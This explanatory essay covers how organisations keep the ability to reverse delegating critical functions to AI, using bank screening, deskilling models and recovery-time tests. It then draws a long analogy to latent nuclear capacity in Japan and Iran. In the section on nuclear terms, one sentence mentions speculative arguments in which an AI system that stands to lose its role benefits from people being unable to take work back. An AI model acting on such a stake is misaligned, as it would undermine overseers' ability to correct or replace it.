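# Keeping the human ability to take back critical functions from AI

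## What reversing a delegation to AI requires

Hospitals, banks, factories, armed forces and public offices are giving AI systems work that their own staff used to do. *Delegation* means giving a function to an AI or other automated system, so that people no longer perform it routinely. *Reversal* means that people, or a substitute system they choose, actually resume the function. The ability to reverse a delegation can be valuable even if nobody ever uses it, because suppliers fail, models have faults, attackers disable networks and governments change their minds. Keeping that ability takes money and practice. How much of it a society should keep, and for which functions, is an open policy question. The long debate about states that could build nuclear weapons but have not is a close precedent.

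Banks screen payments for signs of fraud and money laundering, which they call transaction monitoring. Many have used a rules engine, a program that flags payments meeting fixed conditions, such as a transfer above a set sum to a new account. Analysts then reviewed the flagged payments. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) works through the example of a firm that replaces its rules engine with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the engine.

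Suppose the managers of such a bank decide that people must take over the screening again within a week. They need enough analysts to handle the volume, and those analysts must be able to recognise a suspicious payment without a score from the model. The analysts need payment records that a person can read and software for handling cases. Someone needs the authority to hold unreviewed payments. Unless the staff have practised all this before, they will find out what is missing during the changeover.

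### The right, the switch and the work

The bank probably has a contract that lets it end the arrangement, and it can cut the model's connection to the payment system within minutes, but it would still need a way to screen payments. The legal right to withdraw a delegation, the technical means to stop the system and the practical ability to do the work afterwards are separate, and an organisation can keep the first two for years after losing the third.

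In discussing the "off switch", Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, focus on whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", which a nominal right to withdraw it does not guarantee. Their failure-mode analysis traces how AI could contribute to a catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail, without estimating probabilities. They grant that switching a system off is often a practical safeguard, for instance when a model runs on known hardware. Dependence weakens this safeguard. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

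They also point out that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to. Other copies may keep running, and people or programs may already have acted on the outputs. Switching off the bank's model does not unfreeze an account it wrongly froze last week. They say the power to intervene depends on whether people can observe the behaviour that matters, trace it to a source, find someone with authority to act, isolate the components and run the function by some independent means. They offer this as a way to organise an assessment and give no data, so actual cases are needed to show how often organisations keep the right to take back a function but lose the ability to perform it.

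Taking back a function requires access to the data as well as the skill to do the work. A clinic gains little from having doctors who can still read scans unaided if only the supplier's software can open the images.

The same distinctions hold when people delegate high-level decisions, such as how a government spends its money. Giving such decisions to AI is a *handoff*, and returning them to people is a *handback*, whether the AI or an institution returns them. People may also lose the ability to judge whether they should ask for these decisions back, which is one route to gradual disempowerment, the term some writers use for a slow loss of human influence.

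### To people, to older machinery or to another AI

A *fallback* is the people, tools and procedures that perform a function when the usual system is unavailable. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by the fallback a firm has. With a "substitutable" dependency, the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. With a "degradable" one, it could use a more limited service or do without AI, for instance by having staff do the work by hand or by running a rules engine. An "irreducible" dependency has no viable fallback, and the bank's dependency on its screening model becomes irreducible once the rules engine is gone. For reversal, it helps to split the degradable class, because returning work to people requires different reserves from returning it to an older automated system.

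Returning the work to people is the hardest kind of reversal for an organisation because of *deskilling*, the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. *AI Debris* (2026), which deals with what failed AI systems leave behind, calls the result "capability debris". Organisations that remove a system may find themselves short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human judgement, though they often expect the ability to come back once the system is gone.

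Performance can also drop after the AI is removed because people no longer have a useful tool, even if their own skills are intact. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) distinguishes this from a lasting change in the person. An analyst who lacks only the model's summary of a customer's history needs another way to get it, while one who no longer knows what money laundering looks like needs retraining, which takes far longer. A manager who sees only good results with the AI running can't tell which of these to expect.

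*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that no society can require each person to master every operation they depend on, and that delegation stays accountable if enough capacity remains across the people affected, intermediaries and professional communities. How much is enough depends partly on the volume of work. Forty reserve analysts who can each check a hundred payments a day can cover four thousand, but a large bank may handle millions.

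Older software can handle the volume and reduces much of the need for human skill, though people still have to set its thresholds, feed it current data and read what it flags. Shelby suggests that the bank might keep a fallback ruleset and maintain it. The effort goes into the maintenance, because launderers change their methods, data formats change, and the last engineer who understood the system retires.

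Switching to another AI will often be quicker than returning the work to people, and it counts as reversal when people choose the substitute. They need a second supplier, their own data in a portable form, an interface that lets engineers swap one model for another, and test cases with known answers so that staff can check the new model before relying on it. The switch achieves little if both models run on the same infrastructure or share the fault that prompted the withdrawal. It also leaves people no better able to do the work themselves.

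All of these routes need authority and rehearsal. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a 2010 manual from the US standards agency, lists the standard elements of a federal plan for continuing operations, including human capital, delegation of authority (here, to officials), and tests, training and exercises. Shelby argues that writing a fallback into a plan protects nobody unless the firm also pays for the staff and tools it needs. Those staff must be in post, able to work without the AI, and practising often enough to stay skilled. However, the federal plans cover essential functions for only up to 30 days before normal operations return. A reversal may have no end date, and reserve staff who can work overtime for a month may not be able to do so for a year.

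### Recovery time and tolerable outage

*Recovery time* is the time needed to restore a function to an acceptable level without the system that performed it. *Tolerable outage* is how long society can do without the function before serious harm. The basic test of a fallback is

recovery time ≤ tolerable outage.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, already imposes a similar requirement. Each firm must set an "impact tolerance" for every important service: the maximum disruption it could tolerate, always with a time limit. If a firm judges that five days without a service would endanger financial stability, it must set its tolerance within that limit. Firms must assume that a disruption will occur, regardless of its probability. They then use the tolerance to decide what they require of people, processes, technology, facilities and information, including how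 fast each must recover.

For example, the bank might be able to tolerate a screening outage of up to five days. Managers might need one day to decide and disconnect the model, engineers two days to rebuild the data feed, and supervisors three days to recall and brief former analysts. Done one after another, these steps take six days, which exceeds the limit. If the engineers and supervisors work in parallel, the total is four days, which is within it. But if the former analysts have left for good and replacements need six months of training, rearranging the other steps won't bring the total within five days.

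Some functions tolerate almost no outage, so the human reserve has to exist on the first day. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how large that reserve must be when people take over checking from a failed automated checker. In their example, the organisation needs a checking ability of 1 throughout the interruption, loses 10 percent of its remaining ability each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods have passed. If it starts with 1, its ability falls below the required level, to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 over the next three periods. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

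The starting stock of human ability must be at least K/q^(L−1), where K is the ability required, q is the share that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training counts. If 10% is lost each period and the lag is twelve periods, the organisation must start with about 3.2 times the required ability. It needs less if manual work during the interruption keeps people in practice, or if some trainees are already in training.

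An organisation can also reduce the human reserve it needs. Gan and Gan note that it may need little or none if it can safely delay its decisions or suspend the service. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot confirm that the underlying data is reliable.

Applying the inequality requires knowing when the outage began, which is hard to tell because an AI system can go wrong without stopping. Shelby describes a credit model that keeps scoring every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, because the lender has entered a new customer segment and the pool of applicants has shifted. Harm starts with the bad decisions, but recovery starts only when somebody notices, so the days in between count against the tolerable outage.

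Recovery time can also lengthen as the AI gets better. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent at the moment it fails. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 percent and 21.5 percent, because human skill adds so little in normal running that it stops paying for routine practice. Rebuilding starts at once, and after ten periods the difference between the two organisations is down to about 6 points. A function that could not tolerate ten periods of poor checking would fail the test because its AI had improved.

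*The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism: people get too few chances to learn. In its basic model, people gain skill only from cases they work on in which the AI fails, and lose skill through the cases they don't work on. To keep their skill steady, they must work on a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, people must work on two thirds of the cases when the AI fails half the time, and ten elevenths when it fails a tenth of the time. These results depend heavily on the assumption that checking a correct answer teaches nothing. If it taught as much as catching a failure, the required share in this example would be one half, whatever the AI's failure rate.

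### The nuclear terms and their counterparts

The nuclear debate has its own vocabulary for capacities that their owners hold without using.

| Nuclear term | Meaning | Counterpart for a delegated function |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | A state's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons it does not have; a matter of degree | Whatever capacity remains to do the work without the AI |
| Hedging | Deliberately building or keeping such a capacity as an option | Keeping a fallback on purpose |
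| Threshold state | A state with so much latency that it could build a bomb soon after deciding to; there is no agreed cut-off | An organisation that could resume the work soon after deciding to |
| Breakout time | The time from a decision to build to having enough weapons-grade material for one bomb | Recovery time |
| Reconstitution | Rebuilding a capacity that its owner gave up or allowed to decay | Relearning the work after deskilling |
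| Latent deterrence | Discouraging an opponent by the ability to build a weapon, without owning one | Bargaining power over a supplier who knows the customer can leave |
| Preventive attack | An attack meant to destroy a capacity before its owner can turn it into a weapon | Sabotage of a fallback before anyone needs it |

Breakout time and recovery time both measure how long it would take to bring a capacity into use. Anyone planning a fallback wants a short recovery time, but a long breakout time is useful because it gives other states a chance to react. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme meant that for at least ten years Iran would have needed a year or more to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon at its declared facilities.

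Breakout time also covers only the first stage of building a bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a US intelligence estimate that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. People can underestimate the recovery time of a fallback in the same way. The bank might have analysts at their desks within a day but wait weeks before they catch enough of the suspicious payments, and recovery time includes those weeks.

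The idea of hedging applies more easily. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives the economic reasoning: retained human capability has option value when it allows a useful response to later events, and its benefits can be much larger in some circumstances than in others. Several years without needing that capability are therefore poor evidence that it has no value.

The nuclear debate is worth borrowing from because governments and scholars have had to judge for decades how close a state is to a weapon, how quickly unused knowledge decays, and whether the capacity to build a weapon provokes the attack it might deter. Writing on AI fallbacks is newer, and much of it consists of models and frameworks.

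The obvious difference is that a latent state holds a weapon in reserve, which its neighbours have reason to fear, while a society with a fallback holds ordinary competence. Its neighbours are no safer if its radiologists forget how to read scans. A hospital can therefore rehearse openly, and treat patients while it does so, whereas a state that tested a bomb would no longer be a threshold state. Deterrence and preventive attack are the loosest matches in the table for the same reason. They apply only where somebody gains from people's inability to take the work back: a supplier that wants to keep a customer, an attacker who targets the backups first or, in more speculative arguments, an AI system that stands to lose its role.

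## Japan and other states able to build a bomb that have not

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has tons of separated plutonium, a uranium enrichment plant and engineers who could probably build a bomb within a year or two. Germany and the Netherlands also have the means to make bomb material but have not built a bomb. Political scientists have tried to measure what such states gain and lose by having a capacity they don't use.

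The hardest part of building a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Civilian industries use both processes to make reactor fuel, so a country can come close to a weapon without starting a weapons programme.

### Japan's capacity and its pledge

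At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, 8.6 tons of it at home and 35.8 abroad, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). The plutonium abroad comes from spent fuel Japan sent to Britain and France for reprocessing. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, reports that reprocessing added nothing to the stock in 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock would be enough for more than a thousand.

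Japan is further from an arsenal than this arithmetic suggests. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to make into a reliable weapon than weapons-grade plutonium. IAEA safeguards also cover all nuclear material in the country, as the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) stresses. Inspectors would therefore probably notice if anyone diverted it.

Japan is also not separating much plutonium at present. Its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north, has repeatedly missed its completion dates, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). In March the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected builders to finish the plant in the current fiscal year but expected it to produce no plutonium in that time. An enrichment plant at the same site makes fuel for power reactors, and the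 same technology can produce weapons-grade uranium.

In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have a bomb within a year. Fuhrmann (2024) cites this estimate in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, along with other analysts' estimates of two years and of less than six months. All of these estimates are for a crude device, and a nuclear force that could survive an attack and reach its targets would take longer to build.

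Some former officials have said that this capacity deters Japan's enemies. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, credited it with "very great defensive deterrent functions". *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) quotes an unnamed defence ministry official who expected Japan to start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. As vice-president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea, according to *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025). Such remarks show what officials believe, or want others to believe, but they are weak evidence that the capacity has ever deterred anyone.

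Most Japanese people want to keep the "three non-nuclear principles", a 1967 pledge not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons. *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026) cites an April poll in which 75% wanted to maintain the principles and 21% wanted to revise them. Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* reports another poll, in which 76% supported the principles and 77% opposed "nuclear sharing" with the United States. That poll ran in June and July with a target sample of 3,000 adults, according to Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026).

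Specialists are also wary. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports on a CSIS survey of officials, legislators, academics and executives, in which nearly 80% of the Japanese respondents opposed acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. *Behind the Headlines* (Govella, 2026) finds that a majority oppose it, but that opinion could shift if South Korea acquired a bomb or the United States reduced its military presence.

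The government has been less clear than the public. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in August that Japan "maintains" the principles, but would not say whether its revised security documents would repeat them. For now, the debate is over whether to allow American nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, according to nuclear-news' *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026). Rahman (2026) reports in *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* that the ruling party said on 23 November it would revise the documents by the end of the year.

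### How an unbuilt weapon could deter

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, describes three ways a state might gain influence from a bomb it has not built: deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt.

Deterrence by proliferation is a threat to acquire the bomb, without any threat to use it. Most governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because a newly armed state is harder to coerce or invade, so the threat can restrain a rival or push an ally to offer more protection. In 1973, before Spain joined NATO, its government showed the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study indicating that Spain could build a weapon quickly. Fuhrmann reads this as a demand for more protection. The threat works only if the other government objects to the state having the bomb. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed a Japanese bomb, and if that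 became US policy, Japan would lose this form of leverage over the United States.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb after a conflict begins and then use it. China and North Korea know that Japan could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon on the first day of a war, but they might still hesitate to start a war that could last a year.

Deterrence by doubt requires a state to be so close to a bomb that its rivals can't tell whether it has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that the Iraqis might already have a nuclear device. Iraq had begun a crash programme after invading Kuwait, hoping to have a weapon by April 1991, but the programme failed. Schwarzkopf's forces attacked in February despite the doubt.

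Fuhrmann then sets out three obstacles: the delay before any punishment, the burden on the state making the threat, and the instability the threat can cause. Delay weakens the threat because an attacking leader may not think that far ahead, or may expect to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union could have expected this in 1939, when they conquered Poland in little more than a month. A punishment that arrives years later, perhaps under a different leader, also deters less, even if it is certain. Fuhrmann concedes that a government fearing a rapid invasion would probably need to be within days of a bomb for latency to help.

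Building a bomb is expensive, and it can lead to sanctions and the loss of allies. A state can also carry out a threat to arm only once. A rival who knows this may conclude that the state is bluffing.

The threat can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, because a rival who expects a bomb has a reason to strike the plants early or to build its own. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. The economist Thomas Schelling worried in the 1960s that a disarmed state might start a war for fear that its opponent would rearm first.

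### Three conditions for success

Fuhrmann sets three conditions that address these obstacles: the state must have a known ability to make fissile material, the stakes must be high, and the state's restraint must be visible.

A state that can make fissile material needs less time to build a bomb. Seven of the eighteen countries that pursued enrichment with centrifuges succeeded, taking an average of fifteen years to build a large plant. A state that already has such a plant is therefore many years ahead of a state starting from nothing. The plant also makes a threat to build a bomb more believable, because getting the plant requires a government to spend money and often to resist foreign pressure. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador warned that South Korea's whole security relationship with the United States was at stake.

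Fuhrmann emphasizes active production of fissile material. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, while Argentina was working on enrichment. Foreign governments worried about Argentina and paid little attention to Belgium. By this reasoning, Japan's plutonium stock shortens its path to a bomb, but its enrichment plant does more to keep rivals aware that it could build one.

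High stakes make it plausible that a government would accept the drawbacks of building a bomb. Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, and Japan sent up fighters. Nobody would have believed a Japanese threat to build a bomb in response, but such a threat would be plausible if Japan were invaded or a missile landed on a Japanese city.

Restraint matters because every deterrent threat includes a promise not to carry it out if the rival holds back. A rival that expects the state to build a bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. Governments can show restraint by accepting inspections and by avoiding work that is useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. Deterrence by proliferation can't work without restraint. Restraint also helps with delayed attack, since it gives rivals less reason to strike first, but it weakens deterrence by doubt, because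 a rival convinced of a state's peaceful intentions won't suspect it of hiding a bomb. A state therefore can't get the most out of all three at once.

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed to meet these conditions. In 2025 he rated South Korea lower because it had done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing, and Poland lower still because it had no such capability. Iran had the technology to build a bomb but could not persuade its enemies of its restraint, and it was attacked.

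### What happened between rivals

To test the theory, Fuhrmann and his collaborators spent years listing every enrichment and reprocessing plant ever built, from laboratory rigs to commercial works. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries. Lodgaard, reviewing the resulting book, writes that thirteen of these countries could make only laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten went on to build weapons. Fuhrmann says he can't be certain the list is complete, especially for recent years, though declassified documents helped him check the older entries.

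He classes a programme as unrestrained when political leaders have decided to build the bomb and do not intend to turn back, and the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support. He classes all other programmes as restrained, even if officials sometimes consider building a weapon.

In one test, Fuhrmann used data on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 to examine whether their foreign policies grew more or less alike after one of them gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability. Because rivals' policies can also converge or diverge for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War, he compared these pairs with pairs in which neither state gained the capability. He used matching and weighting to make the two groups as similar as possible, and difference-in-differences to subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the pairs where one state gained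 the capability.

In a made-up example, a similarity score rises from 0.50 to 0.57 when one rival gains a plant, and from 0.50 to 0.52 in the comparison pairs. The estimated effect is 0.07 minus 0.02, or 0.05, which is a tenth of the starting level.

Fuhrmann found that alignment improved by 8 to 12% for at least the first six years when the programme was restrained, but worsened by 10 to 32% when the programme was unrestrained.

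The method assumes that both groups of pairs would have followed parallel trends if no country had gained a plant. This assumption does not always hold. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and three weeks later an elected government replaced its military rulers. Relations with Brazil, its main rival, warmed in the following years. Matching can't easily separate the effect of the plant from that of the new government. The sample is also small, since only 33 countries ever gained the technology, and fewer did so while racing to build a bomb.

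### What UN votes can and cannot measure

Fuhrmann measures alignment by how similarly two states vote at the United Nations, which is standard practice in his field. Nearly every state takes part in the General Assembly's many recorded votes each year, so scholars can compare the declared positions of very different governments on the same questions over several decades. If two rivals begin to vote alike on a wide range of issues, at least one of them has probably changed its foreign policy.

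But most of these resolutions are not binding, so a vote has few consequences for the state casting it. Many are unrelated to a particular rivalry, and governments often vote with their regional bloc. Similarity scores also don't show which state changed its position. If Japan and China voted more alike after Japan gained a plant, China might have become more accommodating, or Japan might have been trying to reassure it. Only the first would be the kind of influence the theory predicts. Some rivalries are also missing from the voting record for long periods. North and South Korea, for example, joined the UN only in 1991.

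Most importantly, an 8 to 12% rise in voting similarity does not mean that war became 8 to 12% less likely. Fuhrmann (2024) also tests more relevant outcomes in *Reaping Rewards*, including fatal military disputes, international crises and US troop deployments. He reports that states with restrained programmes had fewer crises, that those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

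Even the troop result has more than one possible explanation. The United States has protected Japan for decades, and Fuhrmann regards that protection as a major reason Japan has not built a bomb. If China has been careful with Japan, the alliance may explain that better than Japan's plutonium does.

### Why the studies disagree

Earlier researchers disagreed over whether latency protects a state at all. In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with this technology were less likely to become targets in military disputes. But in 2017 the political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark wrote that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". Fuhrmann places them in the "weaponless instability school", his term for scholars who argue that latent capabilities can encourage conflict and arms races. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz held a similar view.

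Fuhrmann's explanation is that these studies, including the one he co-wrote, looked for a single answer where there are at least two. If two thirds of programmes were restrained and improved relations by 10%, while the other third were unrestrained and worsened them by 20%, the average effect would be zero. A few more unrestrained programmes in the sample would make latency look harmful, and a few fewer would make it look helpful. The studies could therefore disagree without either being badly wrong. The example doesn't prove that this happened, because the studies examined military disputes, not UN votes.

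Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, disagrees with Fuhrmann about how close to a bomb a state should be. Volpe argues that a state has the most leverage in a middle range, where others believe both its threat to arm and its promise to stop. They doubt the threat if the state has little technology, and they doubt the promise if it can already produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, because they then see the bomb as inevitable. Fuhrmann thinks that being closer is generally better, provided that the state can still reassure others, and he credits Volpe with drawing attention to that condition.

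Japan fits Volpe's view poorly because it is technically very close to a bomb, yet few foreign observers believe it is racing for one. That may be because inspections, public opinion and the American alliance reassure them. If so, a state without these might lose its leverage much sooner, as Volpe expects. Volpe and Fuhrmann also study somewhat different things. Volpe focuses mainly on extracting concessions, where the other side has to give something up, while much of Fuhrmann's work concerns deterrence, where it only has to refrain from acting. A promise of restraint may be easier to believe when the state making it wants nothing new.

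### What others think the capacity is for

Fuhrmann acknowledges the weakest point in his statistics, which is that his theory concerns what rivals believe about a programme but his data record what its owner was doing. Governments, and even officials within one government, can interpret the same programme very differently. Some Israeli officials, for example, have seen Iran's intentions differently from Benjamin Netanyahu. Fuhrmann therefore regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

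CGTN's *Japan's nuclear moves at odds with public opinion* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary, cites the same summer poll, in which 76% of respondents backed the non-nuclear principles, as proof that the Japanese government is moving away from its own people. A reader in Tokyo might find the same result reassuring. Japan can make its restraint harder to see without changing its policy. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, complains that since 2022 the official plutonium figures have merged the holdings of two organisations that used to appear separately, facility by facility.

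A customer's bargaining power over an AI supplier depends on similar conditions. A bank that has kept its analysts and old rules engine has bargaining power only if it can switch back to them quickly and the dispute is serious enough to justify the expense. The supplier must also believe the bank will stay if it gets reasonable terms. A supplier that thinks the bank has already decided to leave has no reason to offer a better price, and it may cut back support or make the bank's data harder to export. A government that keeps a national AI system in reserve could face the same suspicion from the country that supplies its main one.

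The bank can reduce that suspicion by signing a longer contract and explaining that its drills are for outages. If it really wants the fallback only for outages, the supplier's suspicion matters much less, because the fallback works whatever the supplier believes.

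## Iran, whose ability to build a bomb did not prevent attack

By October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025, and they began a larger campaign in February 2026. Iran's failure is a more direct test of latent deterrence than Japan's experience, because Iran's leaders openly used their nuclear capacity to try to deter an attack, while Japan has never had to rely on its own in a war.

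*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), by Eric Brewer, examines the attempt. It concentrates on October 2023 to January 2025 and then considers the strikes that followed. Brewer is a former US intelligence analyst who now works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington.

### From a weapons programme to an option

In 2003, Iran halted a secret nuclear weapons programme under international pressure and the risk of military attack. In Brewer's account, it then turned to hedging. Iran put most of its effort into enrichment but reportedly also kept parts of its earlier work on *weaponization* (turning fissile material into an explosive device). Officials denied wanting a bomb and often cited Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons.

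The limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement had kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more. By October 2023 that time had fallen to weeks, and Iran held a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but a crude device could use the 60 percent material directly.

Iran had two other deterrents. One was its arsenal of missiles and drones. The other was a network of allied armed groups, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen, which could attack Iran's enemies far from its borders.

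### Confidence, then open threats

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza, groups allied with Iran began attacking American forces in Iraq and Syria. The United States waited through 19 attacks in ten days before it responded, and at first it hit only minor targets. The attacks stopped in early February 2024, after one had killed three American soldiers and the United States had struck 85 targets in reply. By then there had been more than 170 attacks.

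American officials were cautious in diplomacy too. In November 2023 and March 2024 they persuaded their European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA's board, partly because they feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear work.

Brewer believes Iran's leaders saw their nuclear capacity as an asset in these months. Right after the November board meeting ended without a censure, Iran sped up its production of 60 percent uranium. In January an interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. Eslami replied that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. His predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

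In April 2024, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if an enemy crossed a stated line. Israel had bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran had responded by launching more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel to retaliate, the general responsible for protecting its nuclear sites warned that Israeli threats against them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Other officials made similar threats over the following weeks. These threats were what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation.

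Israel's reply was small. It destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site and left the site itself alone. Brewer suggests that Iranian officials may have concluded that their threats had worked.

### How the asset became a liability

Over the next eight months Iran lost most of what protected its nuclear programme. Israel had already shattered Hamas. In September it blew up thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies that it had secretly rigged and Hezbollah had given its members. It then killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, with little effect. On 26 October Israel struck back, destroying twelve solid-fuel mixers at Iran's missile factories and knocking out Iran's best air-defence systems. The Syrian government, Iran's only state ally in the region, fell in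 December.

These losses made the bomb option more important to Iran and harder to defend. Brewer argues that Iran's leaders came to see the option as a vulnerability. As evidence, he notes that they made fewer public threats to build a bomb, supported talks on a ceasefire and on a new nuclear agreement, and kept moving closer to a weapon.

Some of the technical progress was secret. American and Israeli intelligence had detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and work on conventional explosives, all of which could help in building a bomb. US officials did not regard this as a renewed weapons programme, but by July 2024 the intelligence agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began looking into a crude device, presumably because it would be quicker to build.

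This work became a major factor in Israel's decision to attack. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel also killed senior commanders and scientists it associated with weaponization. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs.

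The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, but not the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Brewer describes their aim this time as toppling the government and destroying Iran's conventional forces. They also hit nuclear sites. Iran struck American bases and energy facilities around the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for ships leaving the Gulf.

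### How strong Brewer's evidence is

Brewer draws on the Iranian government's actions, its officials' public statements, press reports, unclassified US intelligence assessments and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He has to infer what Iran's leaders believed, and he warns that they did not all believe the same thing.

Brewer's best evidence is that the threats became rarer as the danger grew. Iran's nuclear sites were probably at greater risk in October 2024 than in April, yet officials made very few threats between Iran's missile attack and Israel's reply. Thirty-nine of the 290 members of parliament called for a change of defence doctrine, but the head of the nuclear programme stressed how many steps Iran would have to take before it could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Leaders who thought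 such threats protected them would surely have made more. The change of president is a partial alternative explanation. Masoud Pezeshkian, a relative moderate, took office in July 2024 after his predecessor died in a helicopter crash, and Brewer accepts that this probably contributed to the turn towards diplomacy.

He explains Iran's move towards weaponization mainly by the collapse of its other deterrents. That explanation fits Iran's later interest in a crude device better than it fits the secret work, which intelligence agencies first detected around March 2024, when by his own account Iran was still confident. Iran's leaders may have wanted to shorten the path to a bomb even while they thought the existing path was deterring their enemies.

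Brewer's main finding is that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. Iran wanted that capability to hold off diplomatic pressure, limit American retaliation, and keep Israel from striking important targets inside Iran. He finds that it helped somewhat with the first two, but only temporarily, and failed outright to prevent the Israeli strikes.

Iran's ability to build a bomb may have contributed little even to the early successes. The Biden administration was an "easy target" for Iranian pressure because it had its own reasons to avoid a regional war. In October 2024, Israel considered bombing Iran's main nuclear sites but did not. Brewer thinks American pressure explains this restraint better than deterrence does. Israel depended on the United States for military aid, and it attacked those sites the following year, when a different president was willing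 to let it.

### Whether Iran's restraint was visible

Brewer writes that Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions for successful latent deterrence and should therefore have deterred an attack. Two are easy to grant, since Iran could make fissile material and the stakes were very high, but whether it met the third, restraint, is disputed.

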